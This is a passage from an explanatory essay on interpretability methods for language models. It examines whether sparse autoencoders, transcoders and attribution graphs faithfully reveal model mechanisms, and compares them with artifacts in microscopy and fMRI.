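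Agreement between dictionaries can also mislead. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another team had reported that features matched well between SAEs for adjacent layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed.

### Assumptions built into the encoder

The seed is arbitrary, but researchers choose the function that sets features to zero, and this choice limits which concepts an SAE can represent with a single feature. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits for three common SAE designs.

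In two of the three designs, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary and off on the other. One of these is JumpReLU, the thresholding function in Google DeepMind's SAEs and Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, which suits concepts that a flat cut can separate from everything else. The third design, TopK, keeps only a fixed number *k* of the most active features. It assumes that concepts lie at different angles and that every concept needs the same number of features.

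The researchers then made artificial data that broke these assumptions. In the first test, they placed clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster representing a concept. A straight line could separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every point in a cluster and nowhere else. The best features in both flat-boundary designs scored 1 for an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 for an inner one.

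A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAEs explained 80 percent of the variance in a cluster only if *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A researcher would have to know how complex a concept is before choosing the *k* needed to find it.

These tests used data designed to make the methods fail, so they show only what could go wrong. But Hindupur and colleagues found related differences in a small transformer they trained on an artificial grammar, and in an image model. Their own design, SpaDE, activates a feature according to an activation's distance from a learned example. Its features matched parts of speech in the transformer and object classes in the image model more closely than those of the other SAEs. SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can divide them too finely. Hindupur and colleagues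 conclude that the choice of SAE determines which concepts a researcher can find.

Even within one design, the result can depend on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98 percent of them with *k* set to 20, but only 23 percent with *k* set to 50. Researchers have no list of correct features for a real model, so they could not calculate these percentages to see which setting was better.

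### Curves that become lookup tables

A dictionary describes an activation by listing active features, which works less well for concepts whose values have a natural order or form a cycle. For example, a model can represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If a dictionary gives each day its own feature, the list records which day it is but not that Sunday comes between Saturday and Monday.

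Numbers are the best-known case. Kantamneni and colleagues present evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring, and add them with trigonometric operations, much as a clock hand adds hours by turning. Attribution graphs of addition instead show what Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call "lookup table features", which respond to particular combinations of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. The same researchers write that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations, because their training objective rewards preserving information but not shape. A transcoder can therefore give the right output for each sum while hiding the single rule that covers them all.

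The same thing may have happened when Goodfire studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer has to be greater than 11. Its cross-layer transcoder had a feature that was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Another feature promoted even numbers whenever the first number was odd, which doesn't seem to help. An earlier study using other methods had described the mechanism somewhat differently. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the pressure for sparsity makes the transcoder's features so narrow, and suggest that graphs for prompts with many different years might reveal the broader mechanism. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* treats the results as a successful replication, but also as a hint that sparse models may break down mechanisms differently.

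Sparse encoding can also change how groups of activations are arranged. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared clusters of activations for months, weekdays and chemical elements before and after encoding in three small models. The clusters moved closer together in eight of the nine cases, and in every model their arrangement changed more for months than for weekdays. The exact figures are unreliable because the researchers first compressed the data to 50 dimensions with a method that can itself distort distances.

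The curve for character counts in Anthropic's 2025 work raises a similar difficulty. An SAE approximates the curve with several directions, but their number and the points where one replaces the next need not correspond to anything in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of features. If they are right, we should expect SAEs trained with different seeds to disagree.

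### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often take it as a good sign when a feature has an obvious meaning. In 2025, Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, automatic methods still produced plausible explanations of the features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that overall interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models in several settings.

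A random network still turns different words into different activations, so patterns in the text carry over into the activations. An SAE can therefore find a feature whose meaning comes from the text, such as one for a word or a punctuation mark, even if the network has learned nothing about it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes applying the same method to a trained network and a random one. Researchers would count a finding as evidence about the trained network only if the random one did not give a similar result. The salmon in the title is the same kind of control. This test would be a useful check on claims that rest only on how easy the features are to interpret.

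The random-network results weaken the evidence for a feature that has only a label, but they don't show that the features of trained models are illusions. They would matter less for findings that researchers have confirmed by intervening. A random network could not have passed the test in which California features changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", because it contains no information about state capitals.

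### When the data do settle the features

Peng and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, only one sparse dictionary fits. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* features from a list of *M*, with directions distinct enough to work out the features from the activation. They also assume that the inputs include every combination of *K* features in widely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer than *K* features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than *M* entries has to use at least 2*K* features for some activations.

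The combination dictionary can describe every colored shape with one feature instead of two only because the inputs are not rich. Red never appears with blue, and color and shape always have equal strength. The dictionary could not describe an activation with twice as much red as circle. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing the word "sidewalktree" for the view from your window, which saves effort until you have to describe a tree somewhere else.

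The researchers also prove a result for SAEs that are too small to hold every feature, as real ones are. With enough variety in the data and the right level of sparsity, a small dictionary should approximately recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones. The researchers tested this on two text embedding models, using SAEs with up to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method, at most 15 percent matched.

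They also predicted that general features lost through splitting should return in very large dictionaries. This happened with the "a" feature, which got worse as the SAEs grew and then recovered. But the dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mainly from a sparsity penalty that is too strict, in which case better settings could correct it.

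This is the best evidence that a dictionary reflects more than the assumptions built into it, but it has limits. The models turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, and activations inside a chatbot may behave differently. The matches again used the generous threshold of 0.7. The theorem also assumes that the activations are sums of a few features, which is what a skeptic doubts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against that assumption.

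Even with a fixed dictionary, the same activation can have more than one decomposition. If a picture contains a red circle and a blue square, the activation in the example is r + b + c + s. The combination dictionary can rebuild this from "red circle" and "blue square", or equally well from "red square" and "blue circle". *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that such cases exist in general. Two SAEs can share a dictionary and have the same accuracy, but activate different features on the same input.

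A condition called restricted isometry rules this out. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where z is a list of feature activities, D is the dictionary, Dz is what the dictionary rebuilds from z, and δ is a small number. In other words, a substantial difference in features has to produce a substantial difference in the activation. The combination dictionary fails badly. If one subtracts one description of the picture from the other, z has a squared length of 4, but Dz is zero.

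A large dictionary has too many possible sets of features for anyone to check the condition on all of them. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the sets that occur in the data. They prove that the features are then nearly unique if the SAE's error is low, the data cover the activations densely, and the features appear in varied combinations. The SAE they designed with these conditions in mind had lower error and was more stable than a standard TopK SAE.

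Other designs also give more consistent features. Archetypal SAEs, by Fel and colleagues, build every direction from averages of real activations. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own. With three colors and three shapes, an inner dictionary of six features would do best by representing each color and shape separately, because it has no room for all nine combinations. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs and kept those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

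Stability alone does not make a dictionary neutral. Researchers could get perfect agreement by always using the same seed, but they would learn nothing about the model. The archetypal and Matryoshka designs are better justified, but they also add a rule that rejects some of the dictionaries that fit. Whether the remaining dictionary matches the model depends on whether the rule is true of the model.

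The activations also constrain the dictionary, though they don't fully determine it. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7, so dictionaries unrelated to the activations would share almost no features. Trained dictionaries share between about a quarter and three-quarters of their features, depending on the model and settings. The activations constrain common features more than rare ones.

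How much this matters depends on the claim. The swap of Texas for California replaced whole groups of features, so it might well have given the same result with a dictionary that divided each state into more or fewer features. The swap is good evidence that the model uses information about the state, but it can't show whether the model represents Texas as one thing or several.

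## Whether the replacement model works the way the original does

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model reaches an answer. The replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it reaches the same result as the original model by the same steps. If the transcoders rebuilt every MLP output perfectly, the graph would have no error nodes, but it could still show steps that the original model doesn't take. Similarly, two programs can sort the same list of names in different ways, one by swapping neighbors until every name is in order and the other by picking out the first name, then the second, and so on.

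*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a philosophical paper, compares the replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse studied in place of a human patient. Findings about the substitute apply to the original only if the substitute is faithful to it.

Similar outputs are weak evidence that a replacement model works the way the original does. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders and compared the pictures that the original and modified versions made for 512 prompts. The pictures were qualitatively the same, and the paper concludes that the transcoders are "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". The comparison shows that the transcoders keep most of what a picture depends on, but it can't show that the two versions compose the picture in the same way.

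### What an activation contains and how a model computes it

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains. If its features make sense and add up to the activation, the description is valid, even if another dictionary would have divided the activation differently. A transcoder is also used to explain which patterns in a layer's input cause which patterns in its output. That explanation can be wrong even when the predicted output is right, and a transcoder that relies on the wrong mechanism may fail on text unlike its training data.

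A set of transcoders can differ only so much from the original model, because it has to match the model after every layer, not just at the end. Olah compares this to sorting, where two programs that must hold the same list in memory after every step are probably the same program.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives some evidence that a dictionary trained to predict a computation stays closer to the model than one trained to reconstruct an activation. Researchers trained both kinds, a transcoder and an SAE, on a model whose true features they knew. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. However, a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder's features could be quite wrong even though its normalized prediction error was only 1 percent.

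### A feature that the model does not have

Olah's toy model takes a list of numbers and removes the minus signs. It needs two units for each number. ReLU is a function that keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Most of the numbers in the inputs were zero, and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognizes p as a whole and writes p to the output:

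contribution to output = p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Suppose that λ is 2 and b is 5. For the input p, the three numbers add up to 3, so the feature's activity is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. It writes (1, 1, 1), the correct output. If the three numbers add up to 2.5 or less, the feature stays off. The ordinary features for these numbers shift a little during training so that they no longer respond to p. The transcoder can then handle p with one active feature instead of three, which lowers its sparsity penalty.

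The model has no such feature. It processes each number separately and handles p like any other input. But an attribution graph for p would contain no error and would show a model that had memorized p.

If the second number in the input falls from 1 to 0.9, the model outputs (1, 0.9, 1). But the memorization feature's activity falls to 2 × 2.9 − 5 = 0.8, so the transcoder outputs (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) as long as its other features stay off. Each of the transcoder's three outputs depends on all three inputs.

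Memorization features appeared only when the training data repeated an input and the loss rewarded sparsity. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and the model it studies is far simpler than a language model. But internet text also contains repeated passages, such as software licenses and famous quotations. Language models very likely memorize some of them, so a memorization feature in a graph may reflect what the model does. The graph alone doesn't show whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

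### Two steps that become one

A CLT can also leave out a step, because its features can write directly to later layers. Researchers demonstrated this in 2026 with a small network whose weights they had set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs within each pair:

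e = ReLU(a − b − 1)  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the whole expression is true. If d were −1 instead, h and i would both be 0.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure for sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each responded to one of the four combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four responded when one of the XORs was false and canceled output that should not be there. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the two steps, and their second-layer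 features read only e, f, g and h.

A graph made with this CLT would connect the inputs straight to the answer, as if the network had looked it up in a table. Setting e to 0 between the two layers in the example above shows that this is wrong. In the real network, e + f + g + h drops to 1 and the answer drops to 0, but the CLT's answer doesn't depend on e, so it stays at 1.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. The penalty for a CLT feature depends on the combined length of the vectors it writes to all layers. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41. If two separate features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 2. So once a feature is active, having it also write to a later layer adds less to the penalty than activating another feature there.

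A lookup table is easy to build for only 16 possible inputs. Twenty true-or-false inputs would already have more than a million combinations, so a CLT for a language model can't skip every step this way. The CLT's shortcut gives the right answer for every input, so it is reasonable to consider it harmless if the goal is to predict answers. But people often use graphs to find out whether a model worked something out or remembered it, and the CLT's graph is wrong about that.

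### Signs of the same problem in language models

Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in their own work. Their 18-layer model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". The graph made with per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph, these features all collapse into features at layer 1.

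Much of this simplification is harmless. In many models, including this one, the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying old information or newer information will drown it out. A chain of Copenhagen features may only be doing this amplification. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups strengthen each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the original model does the same, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful. The per-layer graph does not establish that it does, because per-layer transcoders are also an approximation.

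The researchers who built the XOR network looked for the same effect in real models. They trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small under similar conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, they added up how much each layer's features contributed to the model's answers. The total grew steadily with depth for per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers for a CLT.

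They also compared graphs for the MIT License, a standard software license, at the point where Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The CLT graph suggests that the model simply remembers the text. The per-layer graph includes more general features, including some for lists of present-tense verbs. These verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 prompts without them. When the researchers turned these features down inside the original model, it predicted "selling" instead of "sell". This had a similar effect on a license they had made up, which the model could not have memorized.

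This is good evidence that Gemma uses something the CLT graph leaves out. It is weaker evidence that writing across layers caused the omission, because the CLT and the per-layer transcoders for Gemma came from different developers. The CLT may just have lacked the right feature.

Researchers rarely have an independent account of a language model's mechanism to check a graph against. GPT-2's completion of a sentence about a war that began in 1711 is an exception, because earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the first one and suppress earlier years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes related CLT features, but the one that contributed most to the answer "18" mainly promotes years above 60, almost regardless of the first year. Another influential feature promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The features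 may differ from the neurons partly because Goodfire chose them from a single prompt's graph.

### What interventions can confirm

The usual reply to these worries is that researchers can test a graph by intervening in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they swapped Texas features for California ones, which changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

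Some of the effects of an intervention match the graph by construction. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a certain word more likely. To suppress A, Ameisen and colleagues calculate what the MLP outputs would be without A's contribution, up to a chosen layer. They fix the outputs at those values, keep attention frozen, and let the model run normally from there. The effect of A on B then travels through the same fixed weights used to draw the graph's arrow from A to B. If B reads from the layer where the intervention ends, the match is guaranteed, and Ameisen and colleagues say they get this effect "for free". Only the later effects, on C and on the word, test how the original model works.

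Those later effects can differ from the graph's predictions because mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm them, or because the indirect route through B may not exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. "Sacramento" is such evidence, because the later layers could have produced a different answer. In some other swaps, they replaced Texas with a place that was not a US state and had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

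But an unfaithful graph can pass a test like this. In the XOR example, researchers could suppress the CLT feature that recognizes the combination a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1. The answer would change from true to false, just as the one-step graph predicts, even though the network uses two steps. The researchers would find the mistake only if they changed an intermediate value, such as e. The California swap likewise doesn't show that the model gets from the state to the capital by the route in the graph.

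Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as "very coarse". They usually change whole groups of features, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and report the layer at which the intervention works best. Finer predictions sometimes fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 36 + 59 correctly with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

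They also ran two broader tests. In the first, they took 20 prompts, switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much every later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.72. A graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features strongly affect which others. However, the test ignores whether a feature went up or down, and some of the agreement probably comes from direct effects that are almost guaranteed.

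The second test compared the two models as wholes. The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original 18-layer model, then measured how the activations changed in each. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means they pointed about 37 degrees apart, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If Ameisen and colleagues normalized by the squared length of the original model's change, the error was about 63 percent as long as that change.

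The agreement gets worse with every further layer. The direction of the predicted change drifts gradually, but its size can become very wrong. The researchers suspect this happens because the local replacement model freezes the scaling factors that normally limit the size of activations. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones, at least for predicting the effects of an intervention.

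The CLTs with the largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful than those with smaller ones, even though they had lower reconstruction error. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs on direction, which is evidence that writing across layers is not the main source of unfaithfulness. A CLT could still skip particular steps, as in the license example.

### Training transcoders to be more faithful

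Olah proposes training a transcoder to match how the original layer responds to small changes as well as what it outputs. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of an input number and an output number. For the input p in the toy model, the real table has a 1 where an output meets its own input and a 0 where it meets a different one:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
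| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the numbers used earlier, the memorization feature would put a 2 in all nine places. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Here that is 3 × (2 − 1)² + 6 × (2 − 0)² = 27, a large penalty for using two fewer active features. Calculating the full table for a real layer would take a great deal of computation, but multiplying both tables by random vectors gives an estimate of the difference with much less. In Olah's experiment, the new term removed the memorization feature, although some of the remaining features were still slightly off.

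The transcoder can artificially improve its match to the original model's Jacobian by learning features that are barely active but have very large weights, which change the Jacobian without adding much to the sparsity penalty. A perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable anyway. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts, its Jacobian will include faint traces of them. Olah regards these traces as a side effect of superposition that a transcoder should not copy.

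The work on the XOR network suggests other changes, aimed at CLTs. Developers could calculate the penalty separately for each layer that a feature writes to, so that writing to two layers adds as much to the penalty as using two features. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. Developers could also let each feature write only to the next few layers. Training would then take less compute, but a CLT could still skip steps within that range.

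*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports how well existing transcoders match the MLP's Jacobian when they weren't trained to match it. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. Almost all of that similarity came from features that closely resemble a single neuron of the original model, which scored about the same on their own as the whole transcoder. All the other features together scored about 0.05.

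No method that uses only a few dozen features at a time can score 1. But in the later layers, the same number of the model's most active neurons usually scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder, and came close to the best possible result. The part of a transcoder that follows the model's computation most closely therefore seems to be largely a copy of the model's neurons. The test covers only responses to very small changes, so the other features could still predict the effects of larger interventions.

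The same paper looks briefly at two CLTs. The more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are unfaithful. Faithful connections could also produce this pattern, because a feature that correctly combines the work of several layers would not resemble a single neuron in one of them.

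One remedy is to start training from the directions of the model's neurons instead of random ones. This raised the share of features whose encoder resembles a neuron from 11 to 92 percent and improved the match with the Jacobian. Some of the resemblance may be left over from the starting point, because many features hardly moved in one of the paper's two training setups.

Researchers could also build the replacement model from the original model's neurons instead of transcoders. In the paper, a replacement model that kept only the most active neurons in each layer, plus a small trained correction, predicted text more like the original than the transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. But neurons are harder to interpret, especially when they are only moderately active. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", the best transcoder feature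 for a phrase was most active on that phrase 76 percent of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. The paper does not establish whether the original model represents these phrases as single units or the transcoder introduced those units.

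## How neutral real microscopes and MRI scanners are

A defender of the two comparisons could accept all of this evidence and still call them fair, because real microscopes and MRI scanners aren't completely neutral or complete either. Microscopes leave things out and sometimes show structures that the specimen doesn't have, and MRI scanners calculate their pictures from signals that look nothing like a brain.

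The defender is right about the instruments, but biologists can check which parts of a microscope image to trust. The comparison is fair only if interpretability researchers can do the same with the output of their own tools.

### What microscopes leave out and what they add

Brain tissue is so crowded that staining every cell would show little but a tangle. In 1873, Camillo Golgi developed a silver stain that colors only a few neurons but can show each one's whole shape. *Hippocampal architecture viewed through the eyes of methodological development* explains that researchers could see complete brain cells for the first time because the stain marked so few of them.

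The stain's poor coverage did little harm, because the cells it colored were real. The stain also colors neurons at random, according to *Historical trends in neuroanatomical tract-tracing techniques*, so researchers can stain more tissue to see cells they missed. The gaps in a sparse dictionary are less random. They tend to affect rare concepts, and Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens.

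People can also misread a clear picture. Golgi believed that the branches of axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, joined into one continuous network. *Cajal’s legacy in the digital era* notes the irony that Golgi defended this theory despite the clarity of his own stain. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and argued that neurons are separate cells. Electron microscopes later showed the gaps between them.

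Mesosomes are a more worrying case. In the 1950s and 1960s, electron microscopists saw these folded membranes inside bacteria. One researcher thought they were the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply larger cells with energy. In another model, they held the cell's DNA and divided in two to separate the copies. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls how he came to doubt them. Microscopists usually preserved bacteria with a chemical fixative, osmium tetroxide. Around 1967, he began freezing living bacteria and breaking them open instead, and he found no mesosomes. When he fixed the cells before freezing them, mesosomes appeared. Conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility.

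The fixative produced mesosomes reliably, so repeating the standard preparation more carefully would not have exposed the mistake. Exposing it took a method without the fixative. Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds has the same weakness. It shows that the seed did not produce a feature, but it can't rule out that the sparsity penalty, which all the SAEs share, did.

An artifact can still carry information. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* describes mesosome-like structures that were frequent in bacteria treated with a growth-inhibiting compound and inconspicuous in untreated ones. The structures may therefore indicate damaged membranes even if healthy living cells don't contain them. Similarly, a feature could be a reliable sign of something in a language model without being one of the model's own units.

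### A portrait made from noise

Electron microscope images of single molecules are extremely noisy. Biologists often use a computer to line up each image with a template, a picture of what they expect to find, and then average thousands of images to reduce the noise. This process can reproduce the template even when the images contain no molecule. A figure in *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* shows a portrait of Einstein made by lining up 1,000 images of pure noise with a photograph of him and averaging them.

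An example with two-pixel images shows why. Suppose each pixel is 1 or −1 at random, and the template is brighter on the left. The computer swaps the two pixels whenever this improves the match.

| Noise image | After alignment |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Average: (0, 0) | Average: (0.5, −0.5) |

The four images are equally common and cancel out before alignment. Afterward, their average is brighter on the left, like the template.

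Averaging more noise images makes the false picture clearer. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) proves that the average takes on the template's Fourier phases, which determine an image's contours and edges. The remaining squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of noise images. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) shows, in a related model with rotations and projections, that the bias persists even when the images contain a weak signal. If the template is complex enough, a signal of strength η changes the average only by an amount of order η², so a weak signal made ten times weaker has about a hundredth of the effect.

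This became a practical dispute in 2013, after researchers published the structure of an HIV molecule. Balanov and colleagues write that the main question was whether the images contained useful biological data or only noise.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can record a model's activations exactly. But more data has the same limit for them. Training an SAE on more activations should make its features more stable without removing the bias toward sparse descriptions.

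People could also introduce a bias when they label features. *Structure from Noise* (2025) describes a separate problem in electron microscopy, in which software selects the image patches that best match a template and so favors what the researchers expected. People who label a feature by looking only at the passages where it is most active also work from selected data, so the label may fit those passages much better than the rest.

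### How a scanner calculates a picture

An MRI scanner puts the body in a strong magnetic field, disturbs the hydrogen nuclei in its water with a radio pulse and records the signal they give off. It doesn't photograph one point after another. By varying the field across the body, it measures spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly the picture varies in stripes of a given width and direction:

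s(k) = Σ m(x) e^(−2πi k·x), summed over all positions x

Here m(x) is the brightness at position x, and s(k) is the measurement for frequency k. Once the scanner has measured enough frequencies, a computer can reconstruct the picture without assumptions about what is in it.

Scans are slow, and skipping frequencies makes them faster. The computer then has too few measurements to determine the picture and needs an assumption to choose one. Lustig, Donoho and Pauly (2007), in *Sparse MRI*, assumed sparsity. Their method looks for the picture m that makes

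‖Ψm‖₁ as small as possible, subject to ‖F_u m − y‖₂ < ε

where y holds the measurements, F_u m is what the scanner would have measured from m, and ε allows for noise. Ψ rewrites the picture in a form in which medical images have few large values, for example as the differences between neighboring pixels. The first expression adds up the sizes of those values, ignoring their signs.

The choice of Ψ can matter. Suppose a picture has four pixels in a row. A full scan takes four measurements, but a quick scan skips the last, the alternating sum (first pixel minus second plus third minus fourth). Both pictures in the table fit the other three measurements.

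| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1, 6, 1, 1 | 0, 7, 0, 2 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |
| First minus third | 0 | 0 |
| Second minus fourth | 5 | 5 |
| Alternating sum (skipped) | −5 | −9 |
| Pixels that are not zero | 4 | 2 |
| Changes between neighbors | 2 | 3 |

If the computer looks for the fewest bright pixels, it picks B, which has two bright spots on a black background. If it looks for the fewest changes between neighbors, it picks A, which has a single spot on an even gray background. (No other picture without negative brightness does better on either count.)

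This is the defender's best example, because a hospital scanner can rely on the same kind of assumption as an SAE. But developers of a fast scanning method can check it against a full scan. In the example, taking the skipped measurement shows whether A or B is right. With an SAE, developers already have the whole activation, and sparsity determines how the SAE divides it. Measuring the activation again can't show whether the model represents "red circle" as one concept or two.

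### From blood to brain activity

This kind of scan, structural MRI, shows the shape of tissue. Functional MRI (fMRI), which produces the familiar pictures of parts of the brain "lighting up", is much less direct. Roskies (2007), in *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?*, argues that people tend to mistakenly treat these pictures as photographs of brain activity.

Active neurons change blood flow and the amount of oxygen taken from the blood. Blood with oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood without it, and the scanner detects the difference. The signal changes three to five seconds after the activity, by which time the person has often finished the task. It can also come from a vein some distance away. The signal doesn't show whether the active neurons excite or inhibit others, since both kinds use energy. An attribution graph is more informative here because its edges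 show whether one feature raises or lowers another.

Roskies wrote that scientists understood only in general terms how brain activity, metabolism and blood flow are related. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp and colleagues (2025) measured oxygen use as well as the usual fMRI signal. They found that in about 40 percent of the places where the signal changed significantly during a task, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction.

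Researchers also usually subtract a scan made during one task from a scan made during another, so the same scan can produce very different pictures depending on which scan they compare it with. They average many scans, and if the scans come from different people, they first warp each brain image to a common shape. Then they run statistical tests to decide which differences to color in.

Méloux and colleagues explain that the dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs because of a mistake in this last step. The analysis tested many small blocks of tissue without correcting for the number of tests. If software tests 50,000 blocks and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 50 will seem active even in a dead fish. Reducing the chance for each block to 1 in 1,000,000 lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5 percent.

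Even when the statistics are correct, fMRI conclusions can depend on how researchers choose to analyze the data. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same fMRI data and nine hypotheses. No two teams analyzed the data the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably, even among teams whose intermediate maps of the brain were very similar.

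Méloux and colleagues think that interpretability has a deeper problem than the one the salmon scan exposed in neuroscience. Neuroscientists could fix theirs with a known statistical correction, but several incompatible explanations may fit the same network even when researchers do the statistics properly. Comparing each result with one from a random network would remove some false findings, but Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar".

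Roskies considers fMRI quite good at showing where a signal comes from, and invaluable because it doesn't require surgery. But she calls brain images "belief-opaque", meaning that nobody can interpret them correctly from the image alone. The viewer also has to know which tasks the researchers compared, how they thought the brain divides up those tasks and which statistics they used, whereas a photograph can usually be understood without such background.

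Attribution graphs are opaque in the same way. The finished diagram of boxes and arrows doesn't show where the researchers set the pruning threshold, which features they grouped by hand, or that they froze attention. Anthropic's interactive versions let readers examine some of these choices, but most people see only the diagram. On the other hand, researchers can rerun a model on exactly the same prompt, or change a single word, and record every neuron each time, which nobody can do with a brain.

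### Why biologists believe what they see

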